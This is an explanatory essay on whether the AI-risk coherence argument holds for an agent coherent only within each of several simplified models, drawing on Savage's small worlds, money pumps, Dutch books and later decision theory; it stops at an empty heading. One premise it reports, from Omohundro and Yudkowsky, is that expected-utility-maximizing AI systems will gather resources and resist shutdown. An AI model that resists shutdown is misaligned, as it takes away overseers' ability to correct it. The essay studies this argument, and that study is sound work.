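# Do coherence arguments about AI still hold if an agent is coherent only within each of its models?

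## The coherence argument and Savage's small worlds

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is that it should maximize expected utility, a kind of average explained below. In the debate about the risks of advanced AI, writers have used the coherence argument to turn this advice into a prediction. They argue that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes give up something it values and get nothing for it. Capable AI systems, they conclude, will avoid such losses and so will become expected-utility maximizers.

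The theorems behind the coherence argument concern an agent's preferences within one description of the world. Real agents work with rough descriptions, and usually with several. Someone who buys a car on Monday and plans a holiday on Tuesday considers different things each day. Such an agent might have coherent preferences within each description but preferences that conflict between descriptions. It is not obvious whether the coherence argument has any force against such an agent, and the answer depends on details that short versions of the argument leave out.

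### Expected utility

Suppose a woman leaving her house must decide whether to carry an umbrella. There are two possibilities, rain and no rain, and she gives rain a probability of 0.3. Her utilities are numbers for how much she values each result: 8 for walking through rain under the umbrella, 6 for carrying it on a dry day, 0 for getting soaked, and 10 for a dry walk with free hands. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

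- take the umbrella: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6
- leave it: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

She leaves it at home. With these utilities she would take it as soon as she thought rain more likely than one in three.

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices fit this pattern for one fixed set of probabilities and utilities. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, because the definition concerns only its choices. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change any of the choices.

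### Money pumps

Why should anyone's choices fit the pattern? The usual answer starts from an agent who goes round in circles. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells of an academic in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs only a little money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean, who takes bribes, offers three trades:

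1. The academic gives up A and $20, and gets C.
2. He gives up C and $20, and gets B.
3. He gives up B and $20, and gets A.

He preferred each trade to keeping what he had. He now holds the contract he began with, but he is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

An obvious objection is that if he knows all three offers in advance, he can reason backward from the last. He would accept the third trade, so accepting the second means ending up with A and less money, and he likes C better than that. So he stops at C, having paid once for something he prefers to A. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this simple pump and builds another that works against an agent with foresight. The dean first offers to let him keep A for a small fee, and the offers end if he pays. If he refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B. If he refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for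 C. He would accept the last offer, so at the middle offer he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Foreseeing this, he is choosing at the first offer between B and keeping A for a fee. If the fee is small enough, he pays it to keep what he already owned, even though he knows everything the dean would do. He pays to avoid his own later choices, which come from the cycle in his preferences.

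The money pump also needs a rule about what counts as the same outcome. The academic might object that getting A for a fee when he could have had it free is a different and worse outcome than just getting A for a fee, and that he prefers B to this worse outcome. Gustafsson recognizes that if agents may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices ever breaks a rule, so he treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. That seems reasonable, but it means that even this simple argument from loss depends on first deciding how to describe the options.

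### From circular preferences to a prediction about AI

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, brought this line of thought into the discussion of AI risk. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. Among these, he argued, self-improving systems will clarify their goals, represent them as economic utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat advanced AI as a threat to human survival, later gave the reasoning its best-known popular form in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an entry on a website of mathematical and technical explanations. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

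1. Capable AI systems will avoid needless losses, that is, giving up something they value and gaining nothing they value.
2. To be safe from needless losses, an agent must have preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
3. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is an expected-utility maximizer.
4. Knowing that a system is an expected-utility maximizer tells an observer a good deal about what it will do, for example that it will gather resources and resist shutdown.

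Yudkowsky's examples go beyond cycles. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. However much she likes oranges relative to apples, she is worse off, with fewer apples and no more of anything else, because she traded at exchange rates that no single set of values could explain. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here not trading at all, does better by the agent's own preferences. If she had traded at consistent rates, an observer could have inferred a relative value for each fruit, and those values are already most of a utility function.

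He adds the caveat that perfect coherence takes too much computation in complicated problems. He replies that a machine much smarter than people might still be incoherent in places, but people would not notice, so it would look coherent to them. This is weaker than the original claim because it concerns what humans can detect, and another machine might detect more.

Levine still made the argument in September 2026, in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field. He asked why anyone should expect AI agents to maximize expected utility, and gave "coherence theorems" as one answer. He argues that an agent with circular preferences pays to trade around the circle and ends up poorer, so competition may in time favor agents that look like maximizers. He also gives a separate reason, which is that reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training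 AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. Levine is more careful than Omohundro, writing "may" where Omohundro wrote "will", and he calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture.

### What the theorems prove

The theorem that Levine cites is the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

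- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.
- *Continuity*: a very small change in probabilities does not abruptly reverse a preference.

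If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A theorem showing that preferences with certain properties have a certain mathematical description is called a representation theorem.

The theorem supports only the step from the axioms to expected utility. It involves no trades, losses or exploiters, so the claim that breaking the axioms leads to loss needs its own argument, for each axiom separately. Accounts of the coherence argument often blur this distinction. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, says the theorem shows that other agents or the environment can exploit any decision process that does not maximize expected utility. The theorem does not show this, although the assessment is right to add that it does not directly imply that an AI will be driven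 to become a maximizer.

Money pumps are one way to supply it. Gustafsson thinks he has compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and an argument for continuity that falls just short. His case for completeness is the most contested, because an agent with gaps in its preferences may be able to avoid being pumped by following a suitable policy.

The other way is a betting argument about probabilities. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 as well. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. She has then spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. This argument also makes a substantive assumption, that the agent is ready to take one side or the other of any bet. Binmore (2017),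 in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it.

### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are for dice, but in most decisions the agent isn't given any. The American statistician Leonard Savage addressed this problem in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), first published in 1954 and still the classic statement of the theory. He builds the theory from three notions. A *state* is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act.

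Savage illustrates this with an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

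Savage states seven postulates about preferences among acts. They require, for instance, that preferences form a consistent ordering, and that if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those consequences don't affect the choice between them. From preferences that satisfy the postulates, he derives a utility for each consequence and a probability for each event, so the probabilities don't have to be assumed beforehand. Drechsler (2012) points out in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* that this requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform or easily describe.

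Savage anticipates two complaints that the table is too crude, and he answers both by describing the problem in more detail. The first is that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. The table then needs four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. The second is that a spoiled omelet leads to further decisions. The table then needs more acts, and "break into bowl" should be split into several, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if things go wrong.

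### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage saw that if the description of a decision is repeatedly refined until it includes every later decision, a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live, and must make it now for every contingency. He called this the "Look before you leap" principle and thought it "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its extreme. He remarked that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess by that standard. Instead, they leave later decisions until they arise, which he described as "artificially confining attention to so small a world" that the principle becomes workable inside it.

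In Savage's sense, one world is smaller than another when it neglects distinctions between states. If a dozen eggs, one of them brown, can each be good or rotten, the world of the dozen has 4,096 states. The world of the brown egg has two, and "the brown egg is rotten" corresponds to 2,048 states of the larger world. The *grand world* is a description detailed enough to include everything the person cares about. Savage used the idea "tongue in cheek", as a standard for judging small worlds. He wrote, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds", and he thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

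A small world simplifies consequences as well as states. It treats as a sure consequence what is, in the grand world, an act with uncertain results. In Savage's example, a man named Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and the thousand dollars that either would cost. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure things. But the convertible's greater fragility is worth accepting only if Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm, and neither car is worth having if illness in the family is about to cause a financial emergency. Similarly, the utility of 8 for walking through rain under the umbrella might be an average of 9 in calm rain and 5 in wind, if three rainy days in four are calm.

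This averaging might seem harmless, and for utilities Savage proved that it is: the expected value of a prize in the grand world always serves as its utility in a small world that satisfies the postulates. He found, however, that the probabilities can go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet summer equally likely, and that a convertible is worth 9 more to him than nothing in a dry summer but only 3 more in a wet one, which makes 6 on average. A ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is dry is then worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to him. An observer working in the small world, where "the convertible" is a single prize worth 6, notes that 4.5 is three quarters of 6 and concludes that Jones gives a dry summer a probability of 0.75. His real probability is 0.5. In Savage's general formula, the small-world probability of an event B is

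Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the grand-world probability, h and g are two prizes, and E(h − g) is the average difference in value between them, taken in the numerator over the cases where B holds. Q and P agree only if what is at stake between the prizes does not depend on B.

Jones has done nothing incoherent. A small world can satisfy all seven postulates and yield a definite probability for every event, yet those probabilities can differ from the ones the person holds in the grand world. Savage called such a world a pseudo-microcosm, and kept the word microcosm for a small world whose probabilities match. Some small worlds seem safe, such as one in which numbered tickets drawn from a drum decide who wins the car, because the numbers have no bearing on what a car is worth. But Savage had no general test that a person could apply without "taking the grand world much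 too seriously". He guessed that the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but he called the lack of a criterion "to say the least, ground for caution".

Binmore complains that economists now treat Savage's axioms as binding in every situation, and compares them to people who insist on using flat-earth geometry for triangles the size of a continent. He reads Savage as having forbidden the theory outside small worlds, which slightly overstates Savage's position. Savage ridiculed the idea that anyone could use the theory to plan a whole life, but he also wrote that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. Still, Binmore is surely right that the axioms take for granted the work of making judgments consistent. A person's first judgments are usually inconsistent, as Savage's own were when the French economist Maurice Allais put a set of choices to him in Paris.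 Savage revised his answers until they agreed, which is possible for a handful of gambles but not for everything at once. Binmore notes that physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, even though they know the two contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

Like Jones, an AI system with finite computing power uses a small world for each decision. This report calls that small world the system's *model*. It is a list of states, consequences and options that leaves out distinctions the system might care about. A representation theorem applies to any one model in which the system's preferences satisfy the axioms. The arguments from loss are more demanding. Gustafsson states his for final outcomes, which he defines as descriptions that capture everything the agent cares about. Those outcomes belong to the grand world. The coherence argument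 therefore leaves open which description capable systems' preferences will be coherent relative to.

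## Coherence within a model and agreement between models

An agent can maximize expected utility in every one of its models without being an expected-utility maximizer. Applying a representation theorem to each model in turn establishes only this:

- For every model, there are probabilities and utilities that fit the agent's preferences.

The coherence argument concludes something stronger:

- There are probabilities and utilities that fit the agent's preferences in every model.

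The first statement doesn't imply the second, just as every door in a building can have a key although no key opens every door.

An agent is coherent within a model if its preferences among that model's options satisfy the axioms. Its models agree if one set of probabilities and utilities, defined on a description finer than all of them, yields its preferences in each. The obvious description to try is the common refinement, the coarsest one that includes every distinction made in any of the models. For example, if a family's holiday model separates dry summers from wet ones and its car model separates good health from illness, the common refinement has four states, one for each combination.

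Economists have found the same gap in choices that depend on evidence. *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice* (Borhani and Green, 2018) gives an example in which someone tosses two coins and tells the agent only a minimum number of heads and of tails, such as "at least one head". The agent can learn that there is at least one of each after first learning of either a head or a tail, so the possible pieces of evidence overlap instead of branching like a tree. Borhani and Green prove that when the evidence does form a tree, a plan that obeys a version of Savage's sure-thing principle (roughly, that if you would make the same choice however the evidence turned out, you should make it now) always fits some single set of probabilities and utilities. When the evidence doesn't form a tree, a plan can obey the principle everywhere and still not fit any single set of probabilities and utilities.

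### The conditions for agreement

Suppose that a coarse model treats rain as one event and a fine model splits it into calm rain and windy rain. The two models agree if they meet two conditions:

1. The probability of a coarse event equals the sum of the probabilities of its parts: P(rain) = P(calm rain) + P(windy rain).
2. The utility of a coarse consequence equals the expected utility of what it stands for: u(wet walk) = P(calm | rain) × u(calm wet walk) + P(windy | rain) × u(windy wet walk).

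The woman with the umbrella meets both conditions if she splits her 0.3 for rain into 0.225 for calm rain and 0.075 for windy rain, and keeps the values of 9 and 5, whose weighted average is her 8. If two models describe a consequence identically, the second condition requires it to have the same utility in both, once their scales match. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, note that an expected-utility maximizer who averages like this evaluates an option the same way in the small world as in the grand world.

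The axioms for a single model do not enforce either condition. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2010) makes this precise for beliefs. It gives the agent a separate set of preferences for each way of dividing up the possible states. Applying the standard axioms to each division separately yields a probability for each, with no connection between the probabilities. To get a single probability for all divisions, Ahn and Ergin have to add an axiom, Partition Independence: if two acts can be described in two ways, the agent's preference between them is the same under both descriptions. They prove that the standard axioms and this one are together necessary and sufficient for a single probability. Agreement is therefore an extra assumption, which an argument for the standard axioms alone does not support.

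Observed choices don't always show whether the conditions hold. Jones, in Savage's example, had one set of attitudes throughout, so his models agreed, but the probability of a dry summer inferred from his small-world choices was wrong. A mismatch between inferred probabilities is therefore evidence of disagreement between the models only if the value of each coarse consequence doesn't depend on the events in question.

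In *Uncertainty from the small to the large*, Qiu and Ahn (2021) ask how much an observer could learn from an agent's choices in two small worlds with different states and different prizes, when no available bet depends on both. They characterize the choices that fit one joint probability and one joint utility. Such choices reveal the utility of every pair of prizes and the probabilities within each world. They also reveal the exact joint probability if the value of a prize in one world depends at all on the prize in the other, but otherwise they reveal nothing about how the agent thinks the two worlds are correlated. An agent may therefore have beliefs about how its models are connected that its separate choices never reveal.

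The definition of agreement also assumes that a common refinement exists. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with “Small Worlds”* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2009) does without this assumption. It lets the agent construct a state space for each situation and embeds these in a grand world, which is a more general structure and not itself a state space. This approach may suit some agents better. In the everyday case where one model lumps together what another separates, the assumption holds, because the finer model is the common refinement.

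### One delivery in two models

Suppose a company's software agent orders parts and is waiting for a pump. In its coarse model, the pump arrives on time or late. Its fine model splits the late outcome into three: the pump is delayed by traffic, it misses a connection at a depot, or the carrier loses it and the supplier must send another.

Ahn and Ergin's theory describes how an agent's beliefs might differ between these models. The agent attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E. Faced with a particular list of possibilities, it gives each one a probability equal to its share of the total weight on the list:

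P(E) = ν(E) / (sum of ν over all events on the list).

Let "on time" have weight 3, "late" weight 2, and each of the three causes weight 1.

| Possibility | Coarse model | Fine model |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Late | 2/5 = 0.4 | |
| Late, traffic | | 1/6 |
| Late, missed connection | | 1/6 |
| Late, lost | | 1/6 |

In each column the probabilities add up to 1, and an agent that bets by either column alone satisfies every axiom. But the three causes together have a probability of 0.5, while "late" has 0.4, so the first condition fails. The agent has learned nothing new about the pump that would explain the difference. Raising the weight of "late" to 3 or reducing the weight of each cause to two thirds would make the weights additive and remove the conflict. Coherence within the models doesn't favor either repair.

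One reason for using this formula is that it keeps the ratio between any two listed possibilities fixed, so "on time" remains three times as likely as "late, traffic" however the agent groups the other causes. Another is that it generalizes support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's psychological theory of how people judge likelihood. In one of their experiments, people rated the strength of basketball teams from 1 to 100 and separately guessed each team's chance of winning at home against a given opponent. The chances calculated from the ratings accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the guesses.

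The psychological evidence that Ahn and Ergin collect suggests people often judge as the delivery agent does. Car mechanics changed their estimates of why a car would not start when a list named the components of a part separately. When experimenters divided salary ranges more finely, business students at Duke University changed their estimates of Harvard law graduates' salaries a good deal, but changed their estimates for Duke's own business graduates less. This fits the idea that a list reminds people of possibilities they had missed, and that they miss more in unfamiliar subjects. But reminders can't be the whole explanation. People already know the days of the week, yet their estimates of the chance that Sunday would be the hottest depended on whether they thought of the other six days as a group or one by one.

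A finer list of possibilities can correct an error. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses is 2/3, because he treated three possibilities as equally likely: a head on the first toss, a head on the second after a tail, and no head at all. If he had split the first possibility by the result of the second toss and given all four cases equal weight, he would have got the right answer, 3/4. Splitting can also make an event seem less likely. In an example from *Savage's theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2016), someone who thinks of "war" as one event finds it likely, but finds it unlikely after noticing that one of two countries would have to attack the other and that neither seems about to. But longer lists are not always better. If an agent gives more probability to lateness just because it takes up three lines instead of one,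 the finer model may be the worse guide.

The agent's values can conflict between models even if its probabilities don't. Suppose the supplier says that the pump will certainly be late, doesn't say why, and offers to cancel the order. Cancelling is worth 38 to the agent. In the coarse model, "late" is worth 40, so the agent waits. In the fine model, lateness is worth 50 if traffic caused it, 50 if a missed connection did, and 5 if the carrier lost the pump, because a replacement takes weeks. The causes are equally likely, so the expected utility of waiting is (50 + 50 + 5) / 3 = 35, and the agent cancels. The agent makes opposite choices depending on which model it uses, and each choice maximizes expected utility in its own model.

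The figure of 40 would be right for an agent who thought that only two in nine late parcels were lost, since 7/9 × 50 + 2/9 × 5 = 40. Perhaps the agent took it from earlier orders with a better carrier. The figure is inconsistent only when combined with the fine model's probabilities, because three equally likely causes worth 50, 50 and 5 average 35.

### Attitudes to risk that depend on the source

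An agent's models can also conflict when its probabilities are consistent and the prizes are sums of money. The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from an urn. Many people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn.

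No single set of probabilities and utilities fits these preferences. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the first urn must think red more likely there than in the second. He also prefers to bet on black from the first urn, so he must think black more likely there too. The probabilities of red and black add up to 1 in each urn, so they can't both be higher in the first.

Yet he seems coherent about each urn alone. *Small worlds* (Chew and Sagi, 2008) builds on this observation by extending Savage's idea of a small world to a self-contained collection of comparable events, such as the draws from one urn. It shows that, under weak conditions, the agent is probabilistically sophisticated within each small world, meaning that its choices depend only on the probability that each act gives to each prize. (Expected-utility maximizers are a special case.) The agent's attitude to risk may differ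 between small worlds. On this interpretation, a person who avoids the second urn is more averse to risk from that urn, but thinks his color no less likely there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values a bet on the first urn at $45 in cash and a bet on the second at $38, and that he gives each color a probability of one half in both urns. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, his choices about the first urn fit a utility of 0.5 for $45. His choices about the second fit a utility of 0.5 for $38, so $45 must have a utility above 0.5 there. The first condition holds, because the probabilities for the two urns are easy to combine into probabilities for pairs of draws. The second fails, because $45 is the same consequence in both models but has a different utility in each.

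This conflict is harder to call a mistake than the two about the pump. *Measuring natural source dependence* describes an investor who would rather bet on a domestic stock than on a foreign one, whether the bet is on a rise or a fall. She may feel entitled to prefer risks she understands. She might even insist that losing money on a foreign stock is a different outcome from losing it on a domestic one, because the foreign loss would make her feel foolish. Then her choices may fit one set of utilities, but only because her outcomes are now defined partly by where the risk came from. Gustafsson faced the same issue when he had to say which outcomes count as the same. If the investor cares only about money, her two preferences conflict.

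### Whether small worlds must answer to the grand world

James Joyce, an American philosopher, holds that the conflict is a failure of rationality even if it does the agent no harm. In *Decision Problems*, a chapter of his book on causal decision theory, Joyce (1999) allows an agent to reason with a simplified description, or small world. But the preference it reaches should match its grand-world preference, the one it would have if it took account of everything it cares about. Joyce also wants decision theory to apply to the small-world decisions that people actually face, and *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports that he faults the philosopher David Lewis's version of causal decision theory because it doesn't.

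The requirement rules out contradictions between an agent's models, because all of them must match the same coherent grand-world preferences. To meet it, the delivery agent would have to find out what it prefers all things considered, and then change at least one of its models.

Thoma and Weisberg give two reasons why the grand world should have this authority. First, value lies in the details. Nobody cares about "late" as such, only about what lateness brings, and decision theory is supposed to show how best to achieve what the agent values. Second, a description should include anything that might change the decision. Both reasons seem right about values, and they count against the delivery agent's 40. They are less decisive about beliefs, because an agent that adds detail may also add errors, as when the probability it assigns rises with the number of lines on a list. The requirement is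 best understood as concerning what the agent would prefer after thinking everything through properly, which may differ from what it prefers after reading a longer list.

The philosopher Edward McClennen, in a passage that Thoma and Weisberg quote, rejected the grand world as the standard for an agent's decisions. He argued that even if the world has endless possibilities, an agent has to stop evaluating somewhere and treat the outcomes at that point as final, as "black boxes" with values of their own. This is a good defense of an agent with one model. It is weaker for the delivery agent, which stops at different points in different decisions, treating "late" as a final outcome in one and dividing it into further outcomes in another.

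Expected-utility maximizers at least have a way to comply with Joyce's requirement, since they can set coarse utilities by averaging. Agents that follow some rival theories can't do even that. Thoma and Weisberg's target is the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which lets cautious agents give more weight to bad outcomes. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent, r(p) might be p². Take a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2:

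0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9.

Now lump the two worse outcomes together. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth (1/2)² = 1/4 to this agent, so the gamble becomes a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2:

1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9.

The gamble's value has changed, even though the agent used its own rule to value the lumped outcome. An expected-utility maximizer would value the gamble at 1 whether or not the outcomes are lumped.

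This can reverse a choice. In one of Allais's problems, option A is a sure $1 million, while option B offers a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most people take A. So does Buchak's cautious agent when the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, since A scores 1 and B scores 0.9901. But a person with a million dollars can still fall ill or lose a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a narrow bell curve of possible life outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where the million is worth 1. Option B then scored higher, at 0.900 to 0.887. The agent chose differently in the small world and the grand one, even though its probabilities, utilities and attitudes to risk were the same throughout. Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to final outcomes, so she would say that the first calculation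 misused it. But nobody can carry out the second in full in practice.

The same limit affects Joyce's requirement. An agent can't check its small worlds against a grand world it can't describe, so it can at best hope that what it leaves out doesn't matter. Quiggin (2008) derives conditions under which a limited description is adequate for a decision. These conditions require the agent's beliefs and preferences to separate the propositions it is aware of from those it is not.

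### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

One reply to the delivery example is that it depends on Savage's formulation, and that another version of decision theory doesn't allow it. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, and Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, developed this version in the 1960s. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post that compares it with Savage's, explains that it has no separate lists of states, consequences and acts. There are only propositions, including propositions about the agent itself such as "I will cancel the order", and each has a probability and a desirability. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is

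U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

This axiom is the second condition for agreement. For three causes of lateness with probabilities of 1/6 each, it gives (50/6 + 50/6 + 5/6) / (1/2) = 35. The agent must therefore value the proposition "the pump is late" at 35 in every decision, and can't assign it 40. In this theory, a proposition's desirability never depends on how the agent divides it up.

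That is an advantage for an agent whose attitudes are already unified, but it doesn't show that any agent's attitudes are. The theory starts from one ranking of all the propositions. The delivery agent has one ranking while it uses the coarse model and another while it uses the fine one, so the theory describes it either as two agents or not at all. When a reader of the post asked how inconsistent preferences would appear in the framework, one of its authors answered that the standard formulation assumes complete and consistent preferences. Jeffrey and Bolker have defined agreement very well, but anyone who attributes it to an AI system still needs a reason to think the system has it.

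A single ranking also doesn't always determine the agent's probabilities. In Bolker's theorem, different pairs of probabilities and desirabilities can represent the same preferences unless one adds further conditions, such as unbounded utility. The framework may still be useful for agents whose values are unsettled. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses it to study when an agent should act on its current utilities and when to stop and refine them.

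### Savage's unrestricted domain

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does avoid Savage's awkward requirement that an agent have preferences over every conceivable act, even "nuclear war if it rains". Savage's agent also assigns a probability to every set of states. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a recent post whose proofs are joint work with Jingni Yang, shows that these two commitments together have a consequence within a single model: an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms may be indifferent between an act and another that is better in every state.

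When the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, Savage's axioms imply that each state has probability zero, although all of them together have probability 1. If one act yields a utility of 0 in every state, and another yields 1 in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/3 in state 3, and so on, the second act is better in every state. But the first thousand states have a total probability of zero, so they add nothing to the difference in expected utility, and in all the others the second act's advantage is less than 1/1000. The difference is therefore less than 1/1000. The same reasoning works for any finite number of states, so the difference must be zero. For larger infinities of states, the result needs an additional assumption from set theory.

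The usual remedy is countable additivity, which requires the combined probability of an endless sequence of mutually exclusive events to equal the sum of their probabilities. An endless sequence of states that each have probability zero then can't have a total probability of 1. The drawback is that some sets of states no longer count as events, and only the remaining "measurable" sets have probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that Savage knew of no argument that made countable additivity a requirement, and that Villegas added a continuity condition in 1964 that guarantees it. The problem doesn't arise for an agent with a finite list of states, so it matters little for a real machine. But it means that Savage's axioms, taken literally, don't rule out even the simplest kind of inferior choice.

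### Deriving the model from the agent's choices

A more radical reply is that the delivery agent has only one model, and that the conflict comes from an observer who describes its decisions in the wrong terms. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) provide a theory for this reply in *Constructive Decision Theory*. They doubt that people facing complex decisions have a list of states in mind. Their agent ranks programs, which are instructions such as "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". If the ranking satisfies their axioms, then there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers one program to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The states and outcomes are derived from the agent's preferences, as are the probabilities and utilities.

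An earlier version, *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), applies this to a well-known experiment about lung cancer. One group read how many of 100 patients survive surgery and how many survive radiation, with figures for the treatment itself, one year later and five years later. Another group read the same figures as numbers of deaths. The two groups responded differently. In the theory, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die", which both describe the surgery itself, are separate statements, and an agent need not have connected them. The agent's states may include one in which the first statement is true and the second false. An observer would call that state impossible, but with such states included, the agent's choices can fit a single set of probabilities and utilities.

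The same reasoning could apply to the delivery agent. If it treats "late" and "late because of traffic, a missed connection or a loss" as separate statements, it may give them different probabilities and values without contradicting itself. Blume and colleagues think it would be unfortunate if rationality meant "agreement with the experimenter's view of the world", and they are right that observers often mistake a choice for an irrational one when it is based on a description they find unfamiliar.

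But a defender of the coherence argument should be wary of this reply, because it makes coherence too easy. Blume and colleagues themselves cite Konrad Grabiszewski's result that if the preferences in a finite decision problem are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, they maximize expected utility on some other set of states and outcomes. So the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility predicts very little about what it will do unless we first fix what the states and outcomes mean.

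Blume and colleagues can fix part of the meaning by giving the agent a "theory", a set of statements that it takes to be true in every state. Suppose the delivery agent's theory includes the statement that the pump is late exactly when one of the three causes has occurred. Then "if late, receive $1, else nothing" and "if traffic, missed connection or loss, receive $1, else nothing" are equivalent programs. Every interpretation that respects the theory turns them into the same act, so no probabilities and utilities could justify preferring one to the other. The reply therefore works only for an agent that hasn't connected its two descriptions. That may be true of a patient reading unfamiliar statistics, but it is much less plausible for a system that produced the fine model itself by listing the causes of lateness.

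A ticket that pays $1 if the pump is late pays out on exactly the same days as a set of three tickets, each paying $1 for one of the causes. This is true even if the agent has never connected the two descriptions. If it prices lateness at 40 cents in one model and 50 cents in the other, it has set two prices for the same payout, and someone who knows both prices may be able to trade on the difference.

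## How disagreement between models becomes a sure loss

The delivery agent gives "on time" a probability of 0.6 in its coarse model and 0.5 in its fine model. Suppose a dealer offers it a ticket that pays $10 if the pump arrives on time. The agent is using its coarse model, in which the ticket is worth 0.6 × $10 = $6, so it pays $6. The dealer then mentions traffic, missed connections and lost parcels. The agent switches to its fine model, in which the ticket is worth $5, and sells it back for $5. It now has no ticket and $1 less than before, whether or not the pump arrives on time. If the dealer can get the agent to return to its coarse model, he can take another dollar in the same way.

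The agent's conflicting values lead to a similar loss. Suppose the supplier has said the pump will be late, and the agent has cancelled the order. Cancelling is worth 38 to the agent. In the coarse model, waiting is worth 40, so the agent will pay a fee worth 1 to reinstate the order. In the fine model, waiting is worth only 35, so it will then pay another fee worth 1 to cancel again. It ends up where it started but has paid two fees.

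These trades are the best reason to think that the coherence argument survives. Its first premise is that capable systems avoid needless losses. If every disagreement between models exposes an agent to a loss like this, that premise gives us reason to expect a capable system's models to agree with each other, as well as each being coherent.

### De Finetti's theorem

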